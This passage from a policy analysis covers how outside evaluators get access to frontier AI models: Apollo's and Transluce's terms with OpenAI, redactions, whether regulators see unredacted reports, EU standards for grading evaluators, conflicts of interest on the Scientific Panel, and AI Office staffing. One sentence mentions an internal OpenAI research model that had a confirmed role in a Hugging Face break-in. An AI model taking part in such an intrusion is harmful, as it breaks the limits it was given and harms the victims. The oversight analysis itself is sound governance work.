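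OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI supplies the computing power, equipment and desks.

Under an unusual rule in Apollo's terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently (terms quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would have to find the logs or get OpenAI's confirmation before publishing it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects readers from unverified remarks, but it also gives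 OpenAI some control over whether awkward facts that leave no written record are published.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask assessors to delay publication. For Transluce, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more than redaction. The ban would cover research models like the one with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

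Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and considers the assessors credible, but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well improve OpenAI's safety work, but a government shouldn't count help for OpenAI's researchers as an independent check on them.

### What public authorities get to see

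Neither company's arrangement appears to routinely send findings to a regulator. Transluce's complete, unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's managers but not a public authority. Officials can read the published versions, as anyone can.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee that examined AI, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote to the committee explaining that the redacted information could help other developers move faster, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the company could show MPs the information without publishing it, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

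Government testers aren't guaranteed access either. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to UK AISI. That same month, Anthropic promised outside evaluators employee-like access. It still works with the institute in other ways, but a company can evidently give access to a private evaluator of its choice while withholding a new model from a government one.

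The European Commission is in a stronger position. If it needed METR's full report to check whether Anthropic complied with the AI Act, it could demand a copy from the company and fine it for refusing. But companies that expect regulators to read everything may admit fewer evaluators or show them less. Governments could ask companies to agree beforehand that an evaluator may give its unredacted findings to a named authority in confidence. Officials could then read the redacted passages without revealing them to competitors.

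### Qualifications and grades for evaluators

The AI Office has to judge whether private evaluators are qualified, even when it doesn't hire them. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories normally need independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk, but they can be exempt for reasons that include failing to find a qualified one. Developers can plausibly claim that nobody qualifies if the office sets the standard too high, or choose the least demanding evaluator if it sets the standard too low.

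In July 2026 the office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations, and in October it published a report on their comments. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains that the office wants a system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the subject, such as biology or hacking, know how to test for systemic risks, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

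The office chose the participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some of them were probably commenting on a system that will score their own organisations. The office had little choice, because few other people know the work. But its staff need enough expertise to tell a sound technical objection from one that would mainly help the organisation making it.

A workshop on embedded evaluation will follow in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists questions about which internal models and records evaluators should see, and for how long. Other questions are when a company may delay or redact a report, and whether the report should state how redactions affect its conclusions. METR's and Apollo's terms already give possible answers to the last question. The office also asks whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe cooling-off periods.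 American bank regulators rotate examiners because people who spend years inside a company may start to think like its staff.

The workshop will also consider whether embedded evaluators should receive public grades and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should award them. Grades would make it harder for a developer to hire a weak evaluator without anyone noticing. A regulator is also less likely than a developer to reward leniency. But grades based on past work favour established organisations in a field that needs new ones, and much of the best work is confidential. Evaluators might also avoid criticising the office that grades them.

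The AI Office might avoid some of these problems by borrowing from American oversight of auditors. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies, and its inspectors examine a sample of each firm's audits. The AI Office could similarly rerun a few of an evaluator's tests. It would learn more from this than from a list of credentials, but it would need staff who can run the tests.

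### Conflicts of interest on the Scientific Panel

Some of the panel's 60 members have close links to organisations that evaluate models for AI companies. Marius Hobbhahn is chief executive of Apollo Research, Charlotte Stix has led Apollo's governance work, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. Apollo announced its pilot with OpenAI about five weeks after the panel's special meeting on the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and had presumably been negotiating it for some time. Nothing suggests that this affected the panel's advice, but an organisation that depends on OpenAI for access has a reason not to offend it.

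Article 68 of the AI Act requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. Apollo doesn't develop general-purpose models, so working there doesn't obviously break the rule, even if Apollo depends on a developer's cooperation. Members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from anyone. Each must declare their interests, and the European Commission publishes these declarations with the members' biographies. Members have also signed declarations of confidentiality and commitment.

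Declaring a conflict of interest doesn't resolve it. The Act requires the AI Office to set up procedures to prevent and manage conflicts. Those procedures matter most for the three members who may read a company's documents. Someone whose employer has an agreement with OpenAI shouldn't be one of the three in a case about OpenAI. Conflicts are less worrying in voting because one vote will rarely decide whether an alert is issued, but a conflicted member should still abstain.

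Excluding everyone with such links would make the panel more independent but much less useful, since these people are among the few outsiders who have seen how companies train and monitor their newest models. Even if they join the panel, they might not be able to share what they know. If Apollo's staff found a danger at OpenAI, for example, confidentiality terms might prevent a panel member from Apollo from telling the other members. Companies and the AI Office could agree on an exception to confidentiality for serious risks before the work starts.

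Panel members can also have ties to the office they advise. The published list includes Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's chief scientific adviser. The office should explain how that role fits with sitting on a panel that may have to point out what the office has missed.

### Is a small expert core enough?

The case for doing most of the work in-house is that a state without its own experts can't specify a test, check the result or explain what it means. Britain's nuclear regulator similarly requires power station operators to keep enough expertise to be an "intelligent customer" for contractors' work. The counterargument is that a customer needs fewer people than its suppliers, so a small in-house team can direct a lot of outside work.

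Rough arithmetic for the AI Office supports the reply. If 30 models fall under its systemic-risk rules and each needs four external evaluations a year, on hacking, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, the office will have 120 reports a year to check. That would take five or six specialists, assuming two weeks per report and 44 working weeks a year. Repeating one evaluation in ten, at the 27.5 person-weeks METR spent at Anthropic, would take another seven or eight people. Doing all 120 in-house would take about 75 people.

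The safety unit's 36 people could check all the testing and repeat a sample of it, but couldn't do all of it themselves. Their capacity is smaller than it looks because not all 36 are testers, some posts will always be empty, and two big investigations at once could occupy the best specialists for months. With only 13 people across four subjects, losing two experts on biological weapons could leave nobody able to check the testing in that subject.

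The arithmetic also holds only if the AI Office knows which tests to order. That is a reasonable assumption for hacking, where a model either takes over a network or doesn't, but much less so for loss of control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that outsiders could verify. An official can't write a precise contract for a test that nobody knows how to do yet. The AI Office therefore needs its own researchers in that field, or at least staff who can work with outside researchers as equals.

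The EU AI Office's record so far is mixed. Its October questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, written with the Scientific Panel's help, were a good example of a small core staff using outside experts well. But its safety unit had no head in autumn 2025, and a small core staff can't work well with gaps like that.

Its members also have to keep testing models themselves. Someone who only manages contracts will gradually lose the practical knowledge needed to notice that a token limit was too low. The office could start by having its own staff rerun one external evaluation a year in each of the four subjects and publishing whether they got the same result.
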